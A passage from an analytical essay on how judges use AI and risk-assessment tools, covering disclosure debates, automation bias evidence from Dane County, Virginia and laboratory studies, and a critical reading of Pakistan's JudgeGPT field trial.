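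The main argument for routine disclosure is that the parties know the case best and have the most reason to look for mistakes. They found the errors in CorMedix and Mississippi without any disclosure, so disclosure may add little when the problem is an invented quotation, but it would help more with omissions. If the plaintiff in the age discrimination case learned that a tool had compiled the six remarks, her lawyer would have a reason to search the transcripts for a seventh. Showing both sides the list before the ruling would be better, because lawyers who raise a problem late may lose the right to rely on it, as Torres did.

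Silence about AI use also leads people to guess. A man called Elsbury suspected that HMRC was using AI to reject claims for research tax credits because its letters were so uniform. HMRC refused to confirm or deny this, arguing that an answer could help fraudulent claimants. In 2025 a tribunal ordered it to answer, holding that the public interest in transparency outweighed that risk, according to Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*. The case concerned a freedom of information request to a tax authority, so it does not require judges to explain their own methods.

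McNall himself noted that judges are not generally obliged to describe their research or preparatory work. They do not usually tell the parties which paragraphs a clerk wrote, so it is fair to ask why they should disclose their use of AI. One answer is that a judge chooses and supervises a clerk, and can ask why a case is in the memo. A stronger practical objection to disclosure is that AI is now part of ordinary research and cite-checking tools. If every decision carried the same sentence about AI, readers would soon ignore it, and the losing side might still use it as a ground of appeal.

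Judges who are open about using AI can be criticised for it. In February 2026, a Fifth Circuit opinion in a Texas election case criticised the trial judge, Xavier Rodriguez, for having told the Wall Street Journal how he used AI in an election case, though it conceded that it was uncertain whether the two cases were the same. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes the passage. Rodriguez has described his methods publicly more than most judges have. Zeller argues in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, published on a technology vendor's website, that the newspaper article did not support the criticism. A judge who had used the same tools and said nothing would have avoided it. Yvonne Campos told the conference that only 10% to 12% of 135 San Diego County judges answered a survey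 about AI, and that most were unwilling to discuss their use of it. Such incidents may help explain the low response.

These objections apply more to a standard sentence in every decision than to disclosure of particular tasks. A judge could leave out spelling and citation tools but disclose the use of AI to summarize evidence, list disputed facts or draft reasons, because the tool's choices in those tasks can affect what the judge reads and thinks. Even this narrower rule depends on staff first telling the judge that they used AI. By Neals's account, he could not have told the CorMedix parties about ChatGPT when he issued the opinion, because the intern had not disclosed its use to chambers.

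## How far judges follow machine advice

A judge who knows that a machine produced a score or a summary still has to decide how much weight to give it. Some recommendations would correct a judge's mistake, but a judge who follows all of them also adopts the machine's mistakes. Researchers have studied this choice mostly with risk scores, which often come with a recommendation that the judge accepts or overrides. Court records later show whether the people the judge released came back for their hearings.

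### When advice makes decisions more accurate

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a debt claim is out of time. Advice improves the result only when the judge would have been wrong and the machine is right. It does damage only when the judge would have been right and the machine is wrong. The change in the judge's accuracy is therefore

q(1 − h₁)g − (1 − q)h₂l

Here q is the share of advice that is correct. Without advice, the judge would be right on a share h₁ of the questions where the advice is correct, and on a share h₂ of those where it is wrong. Correct advice fixes a share g of the judge's errors. Wrong advice makes the judge abandon a share l of the right answers, so l directly measures over-reliance.

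Suppose a judge working alone would correctly answer 85% of the questions on which the AI's advice is correct (h₁ = 0.85) and 80% of those on which it is wrong (h₂ = 0.8). Suppose also that correct advice fixes 60% of the judge's errors (g = 0.6), and wrong advice leads the judge to abandon 50% of their right answers (l = 0.5). If the advice is correct on 900 of 1,000 questions, the judge alone would make 135 errors on those 900, and the advice fixes 81 of them. On the other 100 questions, the judge alone would give 80 right answers, but abandons 40 of them because of the advice. The net gain is 41 right answers, or 4.1 percentage points. If only 70% of the advice is correct, it fixes 63 errors but leads the judge to abandon 120 right answers, so accuracy falls by 5.7 points. With these values, the advice has to be correct more than about 82% of the time to improve the judge's accuracy.

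When the machine is 70% accurate, using it lowers the judge's accuracy from 83.5% to 77.8%, which is still higher than the machine's own. A vendor could truthfully advertise that judges using the tool are more accurate than the tool alone, even though the judges would be more accurate without it.

Judges need to tell good advice from bad, because being more sceptical of all advice reduces the gains as well as the losses. If g and l both halve, the loss with the 70% tool shrinks to about 2.9 points, but the gain with the 90% tool also shrinks, to about 2 points. A judge who accepted all the correct advice and none of the wrong advice would reach 94% accuracy even with the 70% tool.

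### The Dane County trial

The best evidence on real decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment tool in court. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) printout, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The interim data cover 1,891 cases. In each, the judge chose between a signature bond and cash bail, and the researchers knew the PSA's recommendation whether or not the judge had seen it.

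The counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions* give these results:

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time. In the trial's figures, however, 70% is the rate of agreement when the judge had not seen the recommendation, so it does not measure how often judges followed the advice. Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendations so often because both were based on much the same record and both were for signature bonds in most cases. If the decisions and recommendations had been independent of each other, but each had kept its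 overall rate of signature bonds, they would still have matched about 57% of the time.

The effect of the advice is the difference between the two columns, 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. With the advice, the judge required cash bail from more of the people the PSA rated risky and from fewer of the others. Because these changes nearly cancelled out, a court that tracked only its overall rate of cash bail would have seen almost no change.

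Other agreement figures need the same caution. The University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) reports that judges in Shanghai accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors prepared with AI and 65.6% of those they prepared without it. The AI may have improved the recommendations, judges may have trusted them more, or prosecutors may have used the system for simpler cases. The cases were not randomly assigned, and simpler cases could also explain why those with AI took 23% less time.

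Errors are harder to count than agreements, because if the judge requires cash bail, nobody finds out how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. A randomised trial can still measure how much the scores change the number of errors, though not the total. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people and the judge gives 700 of them a signature bond. Without the scores, 600 of those 700 turn up for court, and with the scores 620 do. Because people are assigned at random, both halves should contain about the same number, N, who would turn up if they got a signature bond. The judge wrongly required cash from N − 600 of them without the scores and from N − 620 with the scores. The scores therefore spared about 20 people an unnecessary cash bail, whatever N is.

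In Dane County the researchers found no statistically significant change in the judge's errors on missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests, either overall or when they looked separately at men and women and at white and non-white defendants. The PSA alone would have been wrong significantly more often than the judge on missed hearings and violent arrests, and its recommendations tended to require cash from more people who did not need it. A language model tried in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

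The advice changed some decisions, so unchanged accuracy does not mean that the judge never over-relied on it. The PSA may have corrected some errors and caused about as many others, and both numbers could be large. The trial does show that the scores did not help or harm much on balance.

The researchers present these interim results to illustrate their method, not as the trial's final analysis. The same judge also decided cases with and without the PSA, and a judge who sees scores in half of all cases may start to assess the other half in the same way as the tool, which would make the measured effect too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations on the Dane County data to examine how judges' responses to a trial's design can distort its estimates. The researchers have also run another randomised trial of the PSA, and in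 *Triage Score* (2026) they use data on everything the judges could see when they decided. Such data make it easier to separate the score's effect from that of information the judge already had.

### How judges in Virginia used their discretion

Virginia began giving judges risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent felonies, the tool recommended keeping a person out of jail or prison if their score was below a cut-off. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who had almost the same score but no such recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep someone out of jail or prison.

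The scores influenced sentences without making the public detectably safer. Stevenson and Doleac also compared defendants whom the policy covered with those it did not, before and after it began. Judges had shifted prison and jail time from low-scoring to high-scoring defendants, so the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offences stayed the same. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges pick out the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful.

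Age explains part of why judges override risk scores. Young defendants have high scores because youth is one of the best predictors of crime, but judges have long been lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. After the policy began, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who overrides a 20-year-old's score may agree with the prediction and still think prison is the wrong sentence. Counting every override as a prediction error by the judge would therefore understate how well judges predict.

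Stevenson and Doleac found no effect of the scores on racial disparities statewide, but disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. This was partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

Later research on more than 50,000 Virginia convictions also found that the recommendations influenced sentences. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, they made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. The university also reports that fewer people returned to jail when judges followed the advice, a better result than Stevenson and Doleac found for the policy as a whole.

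### Which judges gain by overriding

Overrides of an algorithm's recommendation are easier to evaluate in bail decisions, because the law often limits the judge to one question. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime before trial. A defendant's youth is not in itself a legal ground for leniency there.

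Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge could otherwise look skilled simply by detaining more people. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or face a new arrest. If the figure would have been only 15% had the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest risk scores, the judge's overrides made outcomes worse. The researchers also had to estimate how the people a judge detained would have behaved if released. Cases were assigned roughly at random, so they could draw on judges who saw similar defendants but released more of them.

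One study found that 90% of the judges in its sample did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it.

The two groups overrode equally often and in similar cases, so a court cannot identify its best judges by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating circumstances. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic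 factors such as race, while the stronger judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and money. The groups had similar years of experience, but the stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. These differences are tentative because the sample had only 62 judges, with about six in the stronger group.

The judge in Dane County did better than the tool, while most judges in the city Angelova and colleagues studied did worse. The studies involved different tools and judges, but they also made different comparisons. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of the Dane County cases, whereas the judge required it in 25% when deciding without the PSA. Some of the PSA's extra errors therefore come from its stricter cut-off. Angelova and colleagues' method removes this effect by holding the release rate fixed. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does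 and still give worse recommendations because its cut-off is in the wrong place.

### Laboratory experiments

Researchers in a laboratory can record what a person thinks before and after seeing the advice, which courts almost never do. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) gave laypeople short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, then saw a computer's prediction and answered again. The researchers told them the computer was right 68% of the time.

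Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. That figure includes cases in which the participant already agreed with the computer and had no reason to change. If participants first disagreed with the computer in 30% of cases, for example, they would have changed their prediction in almost a quarter of those disagreements.

Advice that a defendant would not reoffend had more effect than advice that they would. This was unfortunate, because most of the computer's errors were predictions that a defendant would not reoffend. It predicted that 18 of the 50 defendants would reoffend, but 24 did. Based on the published figures, it was wrong about 12 defendants, nine of whom reoffended after it had predicted they would not.

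In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. According to Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants were also more likely to follow a high-risk prediction for a Black defendant and a low-risk prediction for a white one. People can therefore rely too little on the advice overall and still accept it too easily when it matches a prejudice.

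These experiments leave out much of a judge's work. The participants had no defendant in front of them, and the information they got was short, relevant and always in the same form. They probably predicted better than they would in a courtroom, where they would have to ignore a good deal of irrelevant information.

### Is automation bias a danger in court?

Judges often override recommendations based on risk scores, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The scores have modest effects on judges' decisions at most, and in Virginia their influence fell over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this evidence should calm many legal scholars' fear that busy judges will treat a machine's output as a shortcut. Research based on interviews with judges, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also found that judges differ widely in how closely they follow risk tools and that some ignore them.

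The fear has a basis in other fields. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in settings such as aviation have missed problems that an automated system didn't flag and have acted on its wrong advice. Researchers have found similar effects when AI is used in medical diagnosis. In a study of drug prescribing that Agudo and colleagues cite, prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when the system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable.

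The criminal justice example that looks most like automation bias comes from Catalonia, where officials use a tool called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. They see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. But as with the 70% from Dane County, nobody knows what the officials would have decided alone. The 18% is also hard to interpret without the reoffending rate for the other prisoners.

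Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are right that American judges have not simply handed their decisions to risk scores. Their conclusion that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance is less secure, because no field study they review measures how often wrong advice leads a judge to abandon a correct answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. A Wisconsin judge's frequent overrides are therefore little evidence of how much an official who confirms a rating with one click relies on it.

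### From scores to fluent text

The evidence on scores applies only partly to summaries, research answers and drafts. A judge at a bail hearing sees the defendant, hears both lawyers and can form a view without the score. A judge who reads an AI summary of a 400-page transcript instead of the transcript has no separate view of the evidence to compare with the summary. The formula's h₂ then has no clear meaning, because the judge has no unaided answer to abandon.

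A recommendation is also much easier to override than a summary. The Dane County judge could reject cash bail by choosing a signature bond, but to reject a misleading summary, a judge first has to discover what it left out. The low rate of deference to scores may therefore reflect how easy they are to disagree with. Text also comes with reasons, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether it was right or wrong.

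A language model, however, may be right far more often than a risk score, which predicts something inherently uncertain. Stevenson and Doleac found that even a tool they built under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. It is much easier to tell whether a filing contains a signed declaration. If advice is correct 98% of the time and the other values stay as before, a judge who gave up a right answer every time the advice was wrong would still gain about 7 points in accuracy. Worledge and colleagues found a milder version of this among law students using the Default Assistant, who followed some wrong recommendations but were more accurate overall. Total accuracy can still hide a serious problem if the rare errors all fall on the same kind of party.

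### Incentives and blame

In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, telling participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended did not make them more likely to follow the computer's advice. Neither did paying them for correct predictions. Paying them to follow the advice did, but rewarding judges for agreeing with a machine would defeat the purpose of having a judge.

Judges have an incentive to avoid blame. In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many said that releasing someone who reoffends brings a judge more blame than detaining someone who would not have. A low risk score gives a judge who releases someone some protection from that blame. This may explain why sentences for sex offenders fell after Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool, even though the tool only authorised longer sentences.

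Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions behind them stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants' risk. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If so, a judge may follow advice without believing it, and better training in statistics would not change that.

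Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow algorithmic advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A simpler way to change how much people rely on a machine's assessment is to change when they see it. In real systems the assessment usually comes first, and the person then confirms or adjusts it. Agudo and colleagues suspected that people treat the assessment as an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little.

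In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain assessed three criminal cases: a homicide, threats and a trespass. For each case they read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. An AI system then gave them wrong advice, which one group saw before making a judgement and the other saw afterwards. Across the two experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging.

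This result also casts doubt on some of the reassuring laboratory evidence. Participants in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues always answered before they saw the computer's prediction, which may be one reason they rarely changed their minds. The same may not hold for judges who find a score in the file before the hearing.

An experiment with only wrong advice can measure l but not g. Deciding first might make people stubborn, so that they also reject correct advice, and with a good tool this could cause more errors than it prevents. Another experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, used an algorithm that was right in some cases and wrong in others. Participants estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. They were more accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's than when they saw the algorithm's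 first or not at all. At least in that setting, the benefit of deciding first outweighed any harm from stubbornness.

Psychologists call such a step cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a question before they can take the easy answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested it in 2021 by asking people to identify the food ingredient with the most carbohydrate. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who answered before seeing it did better and followed it less than those who saw it first, though they still followed it sometimes. The method takes more effort than reading a written warning like the one *Loomis* requires, which did not change bail decisions when researchers tested it. It also takes time, and a judge with forty bail hearings in a morning could soon start entering a first view without much thought.

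When AI drafts the reasons for a decision, having the judge decide first can create a different problem. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes a court in Shenzhen where the judge makes an initial decision, a language model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. The model cannot anchor the judge's initial decision because it has not yet suggested an outcome, but a judge who has chosen the wrong outcome will receive a well-written argument for it. Liu and Li argue that this can strengthen judges' existing beliefs and amplify their errors. The danger is plausible, but their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence.

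Schlegel, a judge who has worked with these tools, makes the same point in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*. A model that tends to agree with its user may suit an advocate, but it can reinforce a judge's confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

The Shenzhen judges do not write the first draft of the reasons, so they can notice that a decision is unsound only while revising, and they may have little time for that. Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that judges in the city handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, and that the system is spreading to dozens of other Chinese cities. China's top judge warned against over-reliance on AI in March 2026 and said that only judges can bear responsibility for judgments, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line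 on AI in Courtrooms* (2026).

A judge could keep the advantage of deciding first by noting a provisional outcome and then asking the model for the best argument against it before requesting a draft. This would work only if the judge read the opposing argument as carefully as the supporting one. Training might encourage such habits. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) tested an AI assistant with and without training in how to use it, in a field experiment with 1,559 judges in Pakistan.

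## The trial of an AI assistant among Pakistan's trial judges

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with eight in Brazil and 22 in the European Union. At the end of 2024 its courts had 2.26 million pending cases, 82% of them in the trial courts, where judges hear witnesses and write judgments with little research or drafting help. Trial judges in the experiment by Mehmood and colleagues reported an average of 566 pending cases each. In Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), Mehmood says the judges were keener on technology than the researchers because the delays are so long. Some already used commercial chatbots, which often invented Pakistani case law.

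### The tool and the two courses

The researchers and Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy built an assistant called JudgeGPT to reduce that problem. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and retrieves passages from 128,292 rulings and 943 statutes. The search ranks passages by the words they share with the query and keeps the top ten. The model has hidden instructions to cite only the cases supplied, and the judge can open each cited passage from a footnote. The search can miss a ruling that makes the relevant point in different words, and the collection ends in 2024.

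The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 district courts to three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT account | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in a judge's work |
| Access with general course | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with homework and a final project. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and checked its answers and citations against the sources. The course recommended editing and summarising as useful, low-risk tasks. It warned against asking legal questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent, because a model is especially likely to invent something in reply. The general course covered search tools, machine learning and bias, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

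All the judges volunteered, signing up in two rounds. According to an October 2024 design document by Mehmood and colleagues, 979 had registered by February 2024. The researchers randomly chose 487 of them to get the tool and the targeted course that spring, and the other 492 got both in September. Another 580 judges then registered, and the researchers randomly assigned 218 to targeted training, 180 to access and the general course, and 182 to the control group. The control group therefore contains only late registrants, while most judges with targeted training had registered early. Mehmood and colleagues had planned in April 2024 to include both early and late registrants in the control group, but they later replaced that plan.

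Courses were assigned purely by chance only among the 580 late registrants. This matters because the early registrants already used online legal resources more and were more confident in their legal research.

### How much judges used it, and for what

Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average and logged in nearly 60 times. Those with the general course had sent fewer than 50 prompts and logged in about 20 times. Some of the gap came from homework, since the targeted course set five assignments that required AI, and some may reflect the early registrants' greater interest. But the gap kept widening long after the course ended, so homework cannot explain all of it.

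Monthly users of JudgeGPT peaked at 692 in March 2025, while the last courses were running. By May 2026 the number had fallen to 234, out of 1,531 account holders.

Many judges in the control group were using other AI tools. In the follow-up survey, 55% of the control group said they used generative AI frequently in their work. Assignment to targeted training raised that share by 13 percentage points. If the comparison includes only late registrants, the increase is about 8 points, and chance could explain it. Support for using AI in judging rose by about 0.2 on a four-point scale in both groups with access, so this increase did not depend on targeted training.

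The chat logs show what judges asked for. The researchers had a language model sort the conversations by task, and these are the averages for 805 judges:

| Request | Average share of a judge's conversations |
|---|---|
| General legal question | 40% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding statutes or precedents | 12% |
| Advice on how to decide a case | 8% |
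| Summary of, or question about, a pasted document | 4% |
| Translation, critique, personal and other | 5% |

Targeted training led judges to use the assistant more for editing and summarising, and less for general legal questions, than the general course did. General legal questions were still the most common use, even though most judges with an account had taken the targeted training, which warned against them.

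### Handing over the substance

Mehmood and colleagues also classified each conversation by the role the judge gave the AI. About a fifth of requests were what they call substantive delegation, in which the judge asks the AI to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or draft the opinion, with little guidance beyond the facts. For example, one judge asked whether an accused man was entitled to bail in a smuggling case in which the investigating officer had added his name. A request to write a judgment from the facts alone would also count.

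"The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order" would not count as delegation, because the judge has already decided. The researchers put such requests in a separate category, judge-specified tasks, which made up another fifth. They report that targeted training increased this category, but not that it reduced delegation.

On average, judges delegated the substance in 18% of their conversations, but half did so in 12.5% or less, so some delegated far more than others. If the 18% held for all 135,021 conversations up to May 2026, judges delegated the substance in about 24,000 of them.

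These labels describe what judges asked for, and the logs do not record what the judges did with the answers. A judge might ask for a decision, disagree with it and write the opposite. The model that assigned the labels was given only the prompts, and the paper does not describe any check of the labels by people.

The categories can also understate the AI's influence. Nearly 60% of requests were for information, and the paper's example is a judge asking for precedents that support dismissing an injunction application. A judge who asks only for precedents on one side will get a one-sided list, which could shape the decision as much as a draft would.

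### How district exposure becomes 1,848 cases

The trial's best-known result is that JudgeGPT with targeted training led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year in a district with median exposure, a rise of 6.3%. Pakistan's published statistics count cases by district and not by judge, so the researchers could not simply compare the judges in the three groups. They calculated each district's exposure by dividing the number of its judges who got the tool and the targeted course in spring 2024 by all its working judges in 2023. They then estimated

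Yᵢₜ = β(sᵢ × Pₜ) + γᵢ + θₜ + controls + error

Here Yᵢₜ is the number of cases district i resolved in year t, and sᵢ is the district's exposure. Pₜ is 1 in 2024 and 0 in 2021 to 2023. The term γᵢ is the district's usual level, and θₜ is whatever affected all districts that year. The controls are the numbers of sitting judges and vacant posts. The coefficient β therefore measures how much more the number of cases resolved grew in 2024 in districts where more judges had the tool.

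The estimate of β is 9,239, the predicted number of extra cases a district would resolve each year if exposure went from zero to 100%. Median exposure was 20%, so the predicted gain at that level is a fifth of this, or 1,848 cases. The 6.3% figure is that gain as a share of the 29,201 cases the average district resolved each year. The median district resolved only 11,731, so the same gain would be about 16% of its total. The equation predicts 1,848 extra cases at 20% exposure for any district, whether it has five judges or 250.

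Chance did not decide most of the difference in exposure between districts. Exposure is the product of two fractions:

exposure = (volunteers / all judges) × (volunteers chosen / volunteers)

Only the second is random. Suppose Districts A and B have ten judges each. In A, six volunteer and three get the tool; in B, two volunteer and one gets it. Exposure is 30% in A and 10% in B, entirely because more judges volunteered in A. Districts with many volunteers may have had more energetic leadership or better computers, and may have been about to speed up anyway. Comparing districts with the same share of volunteers would largely solve this, but the analysis does not control for that share.

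Mehmood and colleagues offer evidence against such a bias. Before the trial, exposure was not significantly related to districts' caseloads or staffing, and high- and low-exposure districts had not been diverging much. But 2024 was an unusual year. Resolved cases rose nationally from 3.3 million to 5.0 million, after falling to 1.8 million in 2022. Even if each of the 118 districts had resolved 1,848 more cases, that would explain only about 13% of the 2024 increase. If the rest of the increase was even slightly larger in districts with many volunteers, it could produce the whole effect.

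Exposure is a share, so it cannot exceed 1, but the paper's summary table gives it a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. The mistake may be only in the table, but if those values went into the regression, a handful of districts could largely determine β. The estimate stays positive when the researchers leave out any one region, which is somewhat reassuring. They also tried the logarithm of the number of treated judges, which extreme values affect less. With all controls, that estimate is just under twice its standard error, compared with about 15 times for the main estimate.

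The effect is also hard to reconcile with how little judges used the tool. A district with 20 judges and 20% exposure has four treated judges, so 1,848 extra cases means 462 each, a third more than they would otherwise resolve. In their first 40 weeks, these judges sent only a little over 200 prompts each, or more than two extra cases per prompt. A judge might reuse one draft order in many similar cases, and the course may have improved working habits in other ways. Still, confirming a gain this large would require direct evidence from individual judges.

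The return of $38.50 per dollar depends on the same number. If each judge resolves a third more cases, eight can do the work of ten, which would save two salaries of $12,323 a year for $624 in running costs. But no court cut any posts, and the $624 excludes the cost of building and supporting the tool.

In the January 2024 registration, Mehmood and colleagues also listed case numbers only as a secondary outcome, to use if the data became available. That November, they removed case numbers from the summary of their entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials. The tool may well have helped judges resolve more cases, but the evidence for the figure of 1,848 is much weaker than would be expected from a randomised trial of 1,559 judges.

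### What the appeal rate can show

Faster decisions could be worse, so the researchers also looked at appeals. Appeals averaged 19.4 per 1,000 resolved cases. At 20% exposure the rate fell by less than 0.2, and the fall is not statistically significant under the strictest correction for testing several outcomes. These appeals went to other judges within the district courts. Appeals to the higher courts take years, so the researchers could not yet see how many decisions were reversed.

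Almost all of these appeals are civil. The average district had 460 civil appeals a year and 10 criminal ones, although criminal cases were 57% of the cases it resolved. Criminal cases also made up most of the national increase in 2024. If a district closes more criminal cases, its appeals per 1,000 cases will fall even if the quality of its decisions stays the same. The rate can also fall because some appeals against December decisions arrive the following year, while the decisions count immediately.

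Salahuddin Ahmed, a Pakistani barrister, warned in Geo News' *AI use in judicial rulings can lead to erroneous judgments* (2026) that using AI in rulings could produce wrong decisions. A wrong decision leads to an appeal only if the losing party notices the error, can afford to appeal and thinks it worthwhile. If a judgment misstates the evidence and the losing party has no lawyer, the error may never appear in the appeal figures. A stable appeal rate is therefore some evidence against a large increase in obvious errors in civil cases, but poor evidence that the decisions were correct.

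### What the ratings of judgments measure

Judges submitted about 4,000 of their own judgments through the courses. For each judge, a language model compared judgments from before and after the course on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later judgment better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, so chance could plausibly explain it. Length, readability and the number of legal references did not change significantly, nor did measures of bias about gender or religion.

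Two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the pairs without knowing which judgment was later. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0%. The model therefore agreed with the lawyers about as often as they agreed with each other, but neither rate is very high, since random choices would agree 50% of the time.

Neither the model nor the lawyers compared the judgments with the case files. A judgment that clearly explains why a debt is out of time but overlooks a later payment can get a high rating and still be wrong. The researchers counted references to statutes and precedents but do not report whether the cited cases exist, which would have been useful to check because the tool is meant to prevent invented law.

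The judgments may not be typical either. The Academy originally planned to supply random samples of 50 judgments from before and after its training. Judges who submit their own work may choose their best, and those who have just learned to edit with AI may have more good work to submit.

A detection program classified 15% of the control group's text as AI-generated, so the trial compares JudgeGPT with whatever other tools judges had found rather than with a court free of AI. Access with the general course had a positive but very uncertain estimated effect on quality. The paper's ethics appendix warns that access without targeted training may reduce quality, but the main results do not support this.

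### Judges who did not answer

The case statistics cover every district, and the platform recorded all use of JudgeGPT, but the main survey analysis includes only 1,070 of the 1,559 judges. Judging by the paper's tables, it includes about 73% of those with targeted training, 53% of those with access and the general course, and 58% of the controls. If judges who disliked the targeted course were less likely to reply, the survey would make the course look better than it was.

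The researchers tested this by removing people from the group with the higher response rate until the rates matched. The estimated effect is lowest when the keenest AI users are removed and highest when the least keen are. Targeted training probably did increase frequent AI use, but the increase could be anywhere from 2 to 32 percentage points. Another table, which should describe the judges who answered after the courses, lists only 286 of them, including five with access and the general course. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

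The analysis of writing quality covers just 259 judges, and the researchers report no similar test for it.

### Newer models and untested skills

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* argues that the productivity gains are probably a minimum, because JudgeGPT used GPT-4, and later models write better and invent less. A newer model would very likely give judges better answers. Whether it would help them resolve more cases depends on what delays the cases, since a better model would not prevent delays caused by witnesses missing hearings.

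The control group in a new trial would also be different, because judges can now use much stronger public chatbots than in 2024. A specialized tool might therefore add less. Judges may have moved to those chatbots, which would explain the decline in JudgeGPT's use by 2026, but the logs cannot show whether they did. Better answers could also lead judges to check less and delegate more, and results from GPT-4 cannot show by how much.

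The trial did not test what happens to judges' own abilities over time. The follow-up survey came about three months after the course, and nobody asked the judges to research or draft a case without AI, so any loss of skill would have gone unnoticed. ARY News' *AI to be used in Pakistani courts* (2026) reports that under Pakistan's new national guidelines, AI is a supporting tool, and judges and court staff are to receive specialised training. The Academy could use this training to check for changes in skill by giving each judge a practice case to decide without AI before the training and a similar one a year later.

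## How a court comes to depend on its tools

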